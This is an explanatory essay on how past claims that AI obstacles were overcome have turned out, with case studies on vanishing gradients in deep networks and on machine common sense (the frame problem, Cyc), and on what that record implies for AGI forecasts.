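# When AI researchers say an obstacle has been overcome: how such claims have turned out, and what that implies for AGI forecasts

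## What counts as a claim that an obstacle has been overcome, and how can it be checked?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or driving a car. It became a field of its own in the 1950s. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes several "AI springs" since then, with optimistic predictions and heavy investment, each followed by an "AI winter" in which confidence and funding fell.

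At most points in AI's history, researchers had some idea of what was holding their machines back. A capability bottleneck, or obstacle, is a missing ability or technical failure that people think keeps AI systems from doing a wider range of tasks. For example, machines lacked common sense, and engineers could not train networks with many layers. People have repeatedly announced that such an obstacle was gone or soon would be.

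In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in a blog post that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI" in the traditional sense of the term (Altman 2025, *Reflections*). AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, so his claim covered every obstacle at once. Governments, investors and workers would all want to know whether to believe it, and the pursuit of AGI has already influenced where trillions of dollars go. Almost nobody outside OpenAI could inspect what the company knew, but outsiders can look at how similar statements have turned out. Altman's deserves a good deal of weight if most of them held up, and rather less if most failed.

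### The basic terms

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs made of layers of simple connected units loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Nobody writes the weights by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that the network learns from examples, and that when it makes mistakes, the training program adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

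The usual way to do this is gradient descent. The program measures the network's error, then calculates for each weight how fast the error would change if that weight rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is the weight, $L$ the error and $\eta$ the step size. If the gradient for some weight is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. Training repeats this for every weight over a vast number of examples.

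A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. They then train it further to be useful, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. ChatGPT runs on such models.

A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks and a score, used to compare AI systems with one another and with people. If the test questions also appear in a model's training data, which researchers call data contamination, the score comes out too high. Even without contamination, scores often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evaluation gap" and attributes it to tests leaving out much of the complexity of real work.

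A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other named level of AI, will arrive. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and the word is also used for the length of that period. Someone can expect AGI not until 2045 but then a takeoff of a few months, or AGI in 2028 and then a takeoff that lasts decades.

### Four kinds of claim

Claims about obstacles differ enormously in how much they cover, and an invented case shows by how much. Suppose a laboratory's models handle a two-page letter well but lose track of the opening pages when someone gives them a 300-page contract. The engineers find a fix. The laboratory could announce it at any of four strengths:

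1. A mechanism claim: "In our new network, information from page 1 still reaches the output at page 300."
2. A benchmark claim: "Our model beats experienced lawyers on ContractTest, a set of 500 questions about long contracts."
3. An ability claim: "Machines can now understand long documents."
4. A last-obstacle claim: "Long documents were the last thing missing. From here to AGI it is only engineering."

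The mechanism claim is about one technical failure. Any engineer with a copy of the network can check it by changing a word on page 1 and seeing whether the output changes. The claim can be true even if the model is useless with contracts, because information from page 1 may affect the output without the model using it sensibly.

In the benchmark claim, the laboratory asserts a result on a task, measured against human performance. But the result covers only 500 questions. If every answer on ContractTest can be found in a single clause, while real disputes depend on how two clauses conflict, then a law firm can learn very little from a win on ContractTest about how the system would handle real disputes.

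The ability claim has no such boundary. It covers novels, medical records and tax files, including documents that no test has used, and it is false if models regularly fail on even one ordinary kind of long document. The last-obstacle claim is true only if the ability claim is true and no other missing ability turns up. Nobody can test that second condition directly, because researchers can cross known obstacles off a list but can't know whether the list was complete. Only building AGI without any further discovery would confirm the claim.

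So evidence that amply supports one claim can be close to worthless for a slightly stronger one. This matters because claims tend to get stronger as people repeat them. For example, a research paper reports a benchmark result, and an executive later says in an interview that machines understand documents.

Altman's sentence was a last-obstacle claim, and about as strong as such a claim can be, because it named no remaining obstacle. He did hedge earlier in the same post, writing that there was "still so much we don't know". The two statements are compatible if knowing how to build AGI means having a general recipe with many details missing, but then the claim is much weaker than it sounds.

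### "It is solved" and "it will be solved by 2030"

All four of the laboratory's announcements are in the present tense, but each could have been a forecast instead. "It is solved" is true or false on the day someone says it, whereas "It will be solved by 2030" cannot be wrong until the end of 2030, and is then wrong even if the solution arrives a few months later. Recording both kinds of claim together will make forecasters look worse at predicting the direction of progress than they were, or make people who announced success too early look better than they deserve.

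Some statements fall between the two. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposes a scheme for sorting predictions, which Armstrong had already laid out in a blog post, *AI prediction case study 1* (2013). One of its categories is the plan, a prediction that if somebody carries out a certain project, it will reach a certain goal. "We know how to build AGI" is in the present tense but works like a plan, because the way to prove it is to build AGI.

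VentureBeat (2025) noted at the time that Altman's post also gave no timeline for AGI. The post did say that the first AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) "may" join the workforce in 2025, but because of that "may", no outcome could have proved the prediction wrong.

Other leaders' forecasts were almost as hard to check. In Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts AGI "probably a handful of years away". Dario Amodei of Anthropic is "relatively confident" that within two or three years models will appear that gradually become better than people at almost everything. Amodei's range at least has an end date, early 2028. Axios pointed out that most people will have forgotten a promise of "a few years" by the time those years have passed, and the speaker can then make it again.

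### Calibration, the Brier score and the hit rate

When people attach probabilities to their statements, readers can check their calibration as well as whether they were right. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About nine in ten of the things a well-calibrated person calls 90% likely come true.

Suppose a researcher makes ten statements, each with 90% confidence, and six come true. If the statements were independent and each really had a 90% chance of coming true, six or fewer would do so in only about one in 80 such sets, so overconfidence is a much better explanation than bad luck.

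The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, puts a number on this. For $N$ statements, where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the statement came true and 0 if it did not, the score is the average squared error:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Each true statement adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each false one adds $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$, so the researcher's score is $(6 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.81)/10 = 0.33$. Someone who said "50%" every time, which takes no knowledge, would score 0.25. The researcher did worse than that despite being right more often than not. Saying "60%" each time would have lowered the score to 0.24, so 0.09 of the 0.33 comes from overconfidence.

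Hardly any of the famous claims about AI allow this calculation, because they don't include a probability. Altman was "confident" and Amodei "relatively confident", but neither description corresponds to a specific number. If we read a flat "it is solved" as a probability of 100%, the Brier score is the share of claims that were false. That reading seems harsh, since people often leave out hedges when they speak.

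That leaves the hit rate, the share of claims that proved true. In the example it is 60%, whatever confidence the researcher expressed. The hit rate alone doesn't show whether the researcher was overconfident, because six out of ten is a good record for someone who said "probably" but a poor one for someone who said "certainly". With few claims, it is also a very rough estimate. For six successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate runs from about 26% to 88%.

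### Five verdicts and the rules for giving them

Calculating a hit rate requires deciding which claims proved true, and that decision depends on four things. The first is the original wording. People who got a prediction wrong often remember having been right, so Armstrong, in *AI prediction case study 1*, counts only what the predictor wrote at the time and ignores later clarifications. The second is a date, which is the day of the announcement for "it is solved" and the deadline for a forecast. The third is a test that could have failed, meaning some result that would have obliged the claimant to admit the error. The fourth is a verdict that is current as of December 2026, because assessments of AI quickly become outdated.

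A claim that has gone through these checks gets one of five verdicts:

- *Held*: the claim was true as worded and still is.
- *Held narrowly*: it was true of the test or the mechanism only. The ContractTest claim would fall here if the model beat the lawyers on the 500 questions and went on muddling real contracts.
- *Failed*: it was false as worded, and nothing since has made it good.
- *Overtaken*: the stated method or date missed, but somebody got there later in another way.
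- *Open*: the deadline lies ahead, the evidence conflicts, or the wording is too vague to settle.

The proposal that gave the field its name shows why the rules matter. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer working on how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. In 2013 Armstrong judged that the proposal's predictions were "very wrong" and that the tasks had still not been done.

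That verdict now looks wrong. Large language models use language fluently, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds leading systems at or above expert level on standard tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects. Even self-improvement has begun, in a limited sense. According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The four founders had conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The larger ambition counts as overtaken because machines achieved most of it by learning from examples, without anyone supplying those descriptions.

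The founders promised much less for the summer, only that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems". People can still argue about whether this came true, because nobody wrote down what would count as significant.

A verdict covers only whether a claim is true, not whether it was foolish to make. Armstrong, for example, found the Dartmouth plan quite plausible, given what its writers could have known in 1955.

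The verdicts in the middle of the scale also make the hit rate depend on the question. In an invented set of twenty claims, six held, five held narrowly, four failed, three were overtaken and two are open. Leaving out the open ones, the hit rate is 6 out of 18, or 33%, if claims had to be true in the sense people took from them. It is 11 out of 18, or 61%, if narrow successes also count. It is 14 out of 18, or 78%, if overtaken claims count too, on the grounds that the obstacle was eventually overcome, fully or partly, by some route.

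### Which claims survive to be counted

There is no register of such claims from which to draw a random sample. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, built this kind of database for 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, but not for announcements that a particular problem has already been solved. Those announcements are scattered across seventy years of papers, press releases and interviews, and the ones people still quote are not typical.

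People remember spectacular failures more readily than successes. A technical fix that works soon becomes standard practice, and people stop mentioning that anyone announced it. This can make the hit rate seem much lower than it is. Suppose 70 of 100 claims held and 30 failed, and people remember one in five of the successes and three in five of the failures. They would then remember 14 successes and 18 failures, a hit rate of 44% instead of the true 70%.

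There is also a bias in the other direction. Many papers report a fix that nobody else manages to use, and these failures go as unnoticed as successes do. It is hard to say which bias is larger, though for claims that made headlines, the tendency to remember failures probably is.

"Solved" often has no definition, and more data would not fix that. Around the time of Altman's post, news outlets gave three definitions of AGI, and a machine could meet any one of them without meeting the others. In the month of the post, Time gave OpenAI's historical definition as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". VentureBeat gave the company's definition as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Two weeks after the post, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had told excited fans to lower their expectations. It defined AGI as AI that can understand, learn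 and perform any intellectual task a human can.

The matter was no clearer twenty months later, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Fried reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. At the same briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

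Researchers disagree just as widely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser (2026), for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early champion of the idea of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet first. Altman's claim is therefore open, because "as we have traditionally understood it" could fit Agüera y Arcas's definition, under which AGI already existed when Altman wrote the post, or Bach's, under which nobody has built it yet.

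## Did the problem of vanishing gradients stay solved?

Altman's claim is hard to check because people disagree about what AGI is. The claim that gradients no longer vanish is much easier to check, since anyone who has the network can measure its gradients. It is also an important claim, because vanishing gradients made networks with many layers very hard to train until around 2010, and today's large language models have dozens of layers.

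Researchers wanted many layers because each layer can build on what the one below has detected, for example edges, then shapes, then whole objects. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a network with a single layer can't detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

### Why gradients vanish

Suppose a network has $n$ layers with just one unit in each. Unit $k$ multiplies the output of the unit before it by a weight $w_k$ to get $z_k$. It then passes $z_k$ through a curve $\sigma$, the activation function, and sends the result on. A change to the first weight can affect the error only by way of every later layer, so the chain rule of calculus turns the gradient into a product:

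$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_n}\left[\prod_{k=2}^{n} w_k\,\sigma'(z_k)\right]\sigma'(z_1)\,x$$

Here $L$ is the error, $h_n$ the network's output, $x$ its input and $\sigma'$ the slope of the curve.

A common choice of curve was the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. Its slope is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is never more than 0.25. Leaving the weights aside, 20 layers therefore multiply the gradient by at most

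$$0.25^{20} \approx 9 \times 10^{-13}$$

With a step size of 0.01 and all other factors equal to 1, a million training steps would move the first weight by less than one hundred-millionth. The last layer would learn at a reasonable speed, but from inputs scrambled by the untrained early layers.

Larger weights can make up for the small slopes, but only if they are almost exactly right. If each layer multiplies the gradient by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it is left after 100 layers. At 1.1 per layer, it grows nearly 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable, a problem researchers call an exploding gradient.

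The same product appears in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and apply the same weights at every step to a running memory, the hidden state $h$. The effect of an early state on a later one is

$$\frac{dh_t}{dh_{t'}} = \prod_{i=t'}^{t-1} \frac{\partial h_{i+1}}{\partial h_i}$$

so for a gradient, a sentence of 100 words is like a network of 100 layers. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, trace the discovery to Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. Three years later Bengio, Simard and Frasconi showed that learning gets harder as the gap between cause and effect gets longer. They also found a trade-off between efficient learning by gradient descent and holding on to information for long periods. That made the problem look worse than a flaw in one design, because the very networks that stored information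 reliably were the ones that gradient descent struggled to train.

### Five proposed solutions

In 1997, Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with memory cells that keep their value from one step to the next and only add to it. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) identifies the key feature as a recurrent connection with a fixed weight of 1. The derivative from one step to the next is then also 1, so multiplying it across a thousand steps still gives 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber claimed that LSTM could learn dependencies across more than 1,000 time steps. Later versions multiply the old value by a learned "forget gate" between 0 and 1, so the product can shrink again, but mostly where the network has learned to forget.

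In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh proposed pretraining for networks with many layers. They first trained the layers one at a time, without labels, so that each learned to model the output of the layer below, and then trained the whole stack together. No gradient has to cross more than one layer during the first stage, and the second stage starts from sensible weights instead of random ones.

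Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio argued in 2010 that random starting weights would work if their spread was right. Suppose a unit adds up 100 independent inputs. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum varies about as much as each input, and the signal keeps its size from layer to layer. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the signal halves at every layer, and after 20 layers about a millionth of it remains. Similar arithmetic applies to gradients as they pass back through the layers.

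Around the same time, researchers replaced the sigmoid with the rectified linear unit, which outputs $\max(0, z)$. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the slopes along any path of active units multiply to 1, however long the path. In 2011 Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio reported that networks of these units reached their best results without pretraining when they had enough labelled data. Pretraining in its 2006 form had been the usual way to train deep networks for about five years.

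Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015. For each unit, the network subtracts the average over a small batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) says this makes the backward pass insensitive to the scale of the weights. Ioffe and Szegedy claimed that batch normalisation let an image classifier reach the same accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps.

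### The 56-layer network that did worse than the 20-layer one

In late 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that the problem of vanishing gradients "has been largely addressed" by careful initialisation and normalisation layers, which let networks with tens of layers start to converge. But their experiments showed that deep networks were still hard to train.

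"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" (2015) compared plain networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The 56-layer network made more errors than the 20-layer network, even on the photographs that both had trained on. Overfitting can't explain this, because a network that overfits does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. The larger network also had the capacity to match the smaller one, since it could have copied the 20 layers and used the other 36 to pass the signal on unchanged. Gradient descent did not find that solution or any other as good.

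The same thing happened on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. These are the shares of test photographs for which each network's top guess was wrong:

| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 34 | 28.5% | 25.0% |

Kaiming He and colleagues measured the gradients in the plain networks and found they were a healthy size. Training for three times as long did not remove the problem. They guessed that very deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, and left the cause to later work. Researchers could see that deep networks trained badly only after overcoming the earlier obstacle, which had kept those networks from training at all.

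Their remedy is in the right-hand column. In a residual network, a block of layers calculates a correction $F(x)$ and adds it to its own input:

$$y = x + F(x), \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = I + F'(x)$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which for a single unit is the number 1. The derivatives still multiply over many blocks, but each factor is close to 1 when $F'$ is small. If $F'$ is 0.01 in each of 20 blocks, the product is $1.01^{20} \approx 1.2$. Without the added input, the product would be $0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}$.

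That is why many people credit residual connections with solving vanishing gradients, as *mHC-lite* (2026) does. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced them for a different reason, because their plain networks didn't have vanishing gradients. They thought a block could learn to pass its input through unchanged more easily by pushing $F$ towards zero than by reproducing the input with several nonlinear layers.

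Residual networks did what their inventors promised. An ensemble that included 152-layer networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition. A 1,202-layer network reached a training error below 0.1% on CIFAR-10, though it made more errors on new photographs than a 110-layer one (7.9% against 6.4%). Its makers attributed this to overfitting. But the depth problem did not disappear altogether. In *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), going from 32 to 44 layers made training loss about 3.5 times worse in simplified plain networks and still about 1.5 times worse in simplified residual networks.

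### The fixes outlived their explanations

Whenever the early layers of a network change, the inputs to the later layers shift, and the later layers have to keep adjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift and thought that batch normalisation works by reducing it.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the theory by putting the shift back. They added random noise after each normalisation layer, whose average and spread changed at every training step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in an ordinary network without normalisation, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalised one and much better than the ordinary one. The same amount of noise stopped the ordinary network from training at all. They also measured the shift by how much updates to earlier layers changed a layer's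 gradient, and found that normalisation often increased it.

"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" proposes that normalisation makes the error a smoother function of the weights, so that a gradient remains a good guide over a longer step. Other kinds of normalisation worked about as well, including some that made the inputs to each layer less stable. This is strong evidence against the original theory that normalisation helps by stabilising those inputs. The evidence for smoothness is good but less decisive, since a smoother error could accompany whatever makes training easier without being the cause.

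Balduzzi and colleagues also wrote that vanishing gradients had "largely been overcome", and then asked why residual networks still did so much better than plain ones. Their answer was that in deep plain networks, the gradients for different inputs become nearly unrelated. Gradient descent averages over many examples, so if two similar photographs give unrelated gradients, a step that helps with one may hurt with the other. They proved that in a plain rectifier network with $n$ layers and freshly set weights, the correlation between the gradients for two typical inputs is $1/2^n$. At 50 layers that is less than $10^{-15}$, which is indistinguishable from noise even though each gradient has a normal size. In residual networks with batch normalisation, the correlation falls only as about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives 0.14 at 50 layers.

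This fits the 2015 puzzle well, since those plain networks trained badly despite having healthy gradients. But the proof covers only the start of training, and Balduzzi and colleagues left open how much the effect matters later. In preliminary tests, a special choice of starting weights let them train networks of about 200 layers without residual connections, so those connections are probably not the only way to avoid the problem.

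### Recurrent networks after LSTM

Sixteen years after LSTM, *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) still listed vanishing and exploding gradients as two widely known issues in training recurrent networks. One common remedy for exploding gradients is gradient clipping, which scales a gradient down whenever it exceeds a set limit.

Zucchet and Orvieto showed that a difficulty would remain even if gradients neither vanished nor exploded over time. Take a memory unit that keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of its old value at each step and adds the new input, $h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + x_{t+1}$. With $\lambda = 0.9$ an input fades over about ten steps, and with $\lambda = 0.99$ over about a hundred. But $\lambda$ acts at every step, so the longer the memory, the more past uses of $\lambda$ still affect the current state. For unrelated inputs with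 a variance of 1, the typical size of the state's response to a change in $\lambda$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3}}$$

That comes to about 16 for $\lambda = 0.9$ and about 500 for $\lambda = 0.99$. Ten times as much memory makes the unit roughly 30 times as sensitive, so a step size that suits a short memory can be far too large for a long one. Zucchet and Orvieto call this the curse of memory.

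The gates in LSTM and its relatives happen to counteract the curse, so LSTM seems to have worked partly for a reason its inventors did not give. This analysis is exact for simple linear units but only approximate for real networks, although the paper's measurements on gated networks mostly agreed with it.

In the meantime most of the field had moved to transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer uses attention, in which each word draws directly on every earlier word, so a gradient doesn't have to travel back through all the words in between. But the computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length, which is why researchers have kept working on recurrent designs.

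### Do the deep layers of language models do anything?

Transformers still have many layers and rely on residual connections and normalisation to train them. The original design added each block's output to its input and then normalised the sum (Post-LN). Most modern language models normalise only the block's input, rather than the sum (Pre-LN). *Mix-LN* (2024) measured gradients at the start of training and found that they vanished severely in the early layers with Post-LN. With Pre-LN, they stayed healthy in the early layers but shrank in the late ones.

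Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, explain the second effect with the same formula that made residual networks work. Every block adds to a running sum, and the sum's spread grows with depth. Pre-LN divides by that spread before each block, which shrinks $F'$. If each block adds an independent correction of equal size, the spread grows as the square root of the depth, and $F'$ at the hundredth block is a tenth of its size at the first. Under other assumptions the spread can grow much faster. As $F'$ approaches zero, $I + F'$ approaches $I$, so the gradient does not vanish, but the block passes its input on almost unchanged.

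To test this, Sun and colleagues removed layers from trained models one at a time and measured how far test scores fell. In DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA2-13B, removing many of the layers beyond the 18th in this way had little effect on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. In BERT-Large, an older Post-LN model tested on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, removing late layers did the most damage. They found the same contrast when they trained two small models that differed only in the position of the normalisation. A pruning method in *SimDiff* (2026) removed layers in bulk, cutting a quarter of LLaMA2-7B while keeping over 91% of its performance.

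Language models may not be wasting half their depth, because layers that do little individually can matter together. If 20 layers each make a twentieth of an improvement, removing one loses little, while removing all 20 loses the whole improvement. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) supports the idea that many layers make small, similar updates. The part of the error that depends on depth is roughly proportional to one over the number of layers, so doubling the layers roughly halves that part, which is inefficient but still an improvement. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, found that which layers look removable depends heavily on how the researchers set up the test, and not only on the layers themselves.

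Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, give another reason for caution. They compared the internal states of 16 language models layer by layer and calculated an "effective depth", which is 1 if all the states are alike and equals the number of layers if they are unrelated. The larger models, with 32 to 64 layers, scored between 1.15 and 2.30. These scores are low partly because each state is the sum of everything before it, which makes neighbouring states look alike whatever the layers do. Even if each of $n$ layers added something entirely new, the score would be $2n/(n+1)$, just under 2. Most of the models still fell 20–44% below that benchmark, largely because their layers' updates resemble one another.

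Sun and colleagues divided the output of each normalisation by the square root of the layer's number, which improved their models of up to 7 billion parameters (weights). In the experiments in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), however, this did not make later layers more useful, while adding layers gradually during training did.

Much deeper transformers are still hard to train. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested models with up to 512 layers. Post-LN training broke down from 192 layers, and Pre-LN stopped improving after 256 and was worse at 512, though the 512-layer results come from one run each. The paper's own method did better at every depth. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) identifies vanishing gradients as the central failure of Post-LN and reports that a modified design trains reliably beyond 1,000 layers.

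### How DeepSeek ran into the product again

A 2024 design, hyper-connections, replaced the single running sum with several parallel streams, which each layer mixes using a learned matrix $H$. The signal that used to pass through unchanged is now multiplied by $H_1$, then $H_2$, and so on. Hochreiter described the same kind of product in 1991.

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model of this kind at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Around training step 12,000, the error suddenly jumped. They found that the combined matrices amplified the signal by a factor of up to about 3,000, whereas a plain residual connection gives a factor of exactly 1. Even a gain of 1.1 per layer compounds to about 3,000 after 84 layers.

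They solved this by allowing only matrices with no negative entries in which every row and every column adds up to 1. Such a matrix takes weighted averages of the streams, and multiplying any number of these matrices gives another of the same kind, so the gain cannot build up. In practice the company's software meets the condition only approximately, and the largest gain was about 1.6. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model scored 51.0, compared with 48.9 with unrestricted mixing and 43.8 with ordinary residual connections. Training took 6.7% longer. DeepSeek then used the method in a released series of models, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes.

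### Verdicts

The claim about the mechanism held up. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote in 2015 that vanishing gradients were "largely addressed" for networks with tens of layers, and engineers have routinely trained networks of that depth since. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) similarly counts vanishing gradients among the barriers that later breakthroughs "mitigated, rather than eliminated". That seems right, because backpropagation through any deep network still multiplies many factors together. Engineers keep those factors near 1, and the problem returns when a new design lets them drift, as happened at DeepSeek.

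The wider hopes were less fully met. Many people expected recurrent networks to learn long-range dependencies once gradients stopped vanishing. LSTM helped a great deal, but very long texts became manageable only with attention. Other methods replaced pretraining as the way to train deep networks. Batch normalisation works, but Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation of why it works did not hold up.

Engineers hoped they could then improve a network just by adding layers, but this proved true only within limits. It worked for residual networks up to about 150 layers on ImageNet. Depth still helps language models too, but additional layers help less and sometimes hurt performance. Nobody will know whether Chen and Wei's design changes this until someone trains a large, competitive model with many hundreds of layers.

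## Did machines acquire common sense?

Better training methods let a network learn more, but they don't determine what it learns. Common sense has worried AI researchers since the 1950s. It is the everyday knowledge that people rarely state because everyone has it, such as that a dropped cup falls or that nobody can be in two cities at once.

In November 1958 John McCarthy, who had written the Dartmouth proposal with three colleagues, presented *Programs with Common Sense* at a symposium in Teddington, England. The paper appeared in print in 1959. He was planning a program called the advice taker, which he and Minsky described in a progress report as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. A user could tell the program that the car is at home, and it would work out when that mattered. In McCarthy's main example, a man at his desk wants to get to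 the airport. From a few facts about desks, cars and roads, the program should conclude that he can walk to his car and drive.

McCarthy counted a program as having common sense if it works out on its own "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it is told and already knows. By this definition, a program needs no eyes or hands to have common sense. McCarthy never specified how wide the class must be. He promised little, and warned that people might not realise how far the field was from programs that learn from experience as well as humans do.

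### The frame problem

McCarthy wanted to write the facts in formal logic, and in 1969 he and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty with this, the frame problem, which is how to state briefly what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose a kitchen robot moves a cup from the table to the shelf, and its programmer has written a rule that the cup is then on the shelf. That rule doesn't imply that the lamp is still on or that the cup is still blue. The programmer has to add a rule for each of these facts, such as "if the lamp is on and the robot moves a cup, the lamp stays on". With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, that could mean nearly 100,000 rules, almost all of them about things that stay the same.

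An obvious fix is a general rule that everything stays as it was unless something changes it. Researchers built logics in which a program assumes as few exceptions to this rule as possible. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale showed that this fails on a short story now known as the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred. Any reader concludes that Fred dies, which takes one exception to the rule, since he stops being alive. But Fred could also survive with only one exception, if the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait. The logic doesn't favor either version, so the program can't conclude that Fred is dead.

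Raymond Reiter published a neat solution in 1991. For each fact, the programmer writes a single rule that lists everything that can make it true or false. For an action $a$, the rules for the gun and for Fred are

$$\text{loaded after } a \iff (a = \text{load}) \ \text{ or } \ (\text{loaded before } a \ \text{ and } \ a \neq \text{shoot})$$

$$\text{alive after } a \iff (\text{alive before } a) \ \text{ and not } \ (a = \text{shoot} \ \text{ and } \ \text{loaded before } a)$$

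Waiting is neither loading nor shooting, so by the first rule the gun stays loaded, and by the second Fred dies. A thousand facts now need about a thousand rules. Reiter's title called this a simple solution "(sometimes)", because the lists have to be complete and indirect effects cause trouble, as when moving a tray also moves the cups on it. Murray Shanahan's book *Solving the Frame Problem* (1997) described another approach, in which the program first works out what each event does, then assumes that everything else persists. The book also covered simultaneous actions and gradual change, such as a sink filling with water.

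These solutions dealt with the logical problem well enough for most work in logic-based AI. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor were concerned with the wider problem of how a person who moves a cup thinks of the few things that matter, such as whether there is coffee in it, without checking millions of beliefs one by one. Reiter's rules don't help with that. They also work only if somebody has already written down what affects what, and nobody had done that for everyday life.

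### Writing common sense down by hand

Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc in 1984 to give machines common sense. He thought AI was stuck because a program could not understand what it read without common sense, and could not acquire common sense without reading. His solution was to enter about a million facts by hand (Lenat 1995, *CYC*). He expected the program to then be able to collect further knowledge through reading and machine learning, beginning in the mid-1990s. The project's first published plan, from 1985, was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and some 30,000 by 1993.

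By 1995 the Cyc team had entered roughly a million assertions about 100,000 concepts, which took a person-century of work. These included that people can usually see each other's noses but not their hearts, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Most assertions were true only by default, since a surgeon can see a heart, so the team filed each one under the contexts in which it applied. At first they gave every assertion a numerical certainty, but they stopped because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Lenat wrote that Cyc was approaching the point of supporting learning from text, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years.

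But Cyc never reached that point. According to Liu's *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, it took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce 30 million rules, and Liu found no evidence of general intelligence. In a passage reprinted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Liu writes that Lenat kept predicting an imminent breakthrough.

These totals allow a rough check on whether Cyc began to learn on its own. Up to 1995, the team added about 10,000 assertions per person-year. From then on it added 29 million in 1,900 person-years, or about 15,000 per person-year. If Cyc had begun to learn on its own, the rate should have risen far more, because the program would have been adding facts without anyone's help. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but an increase that large would be noticeable anyway.

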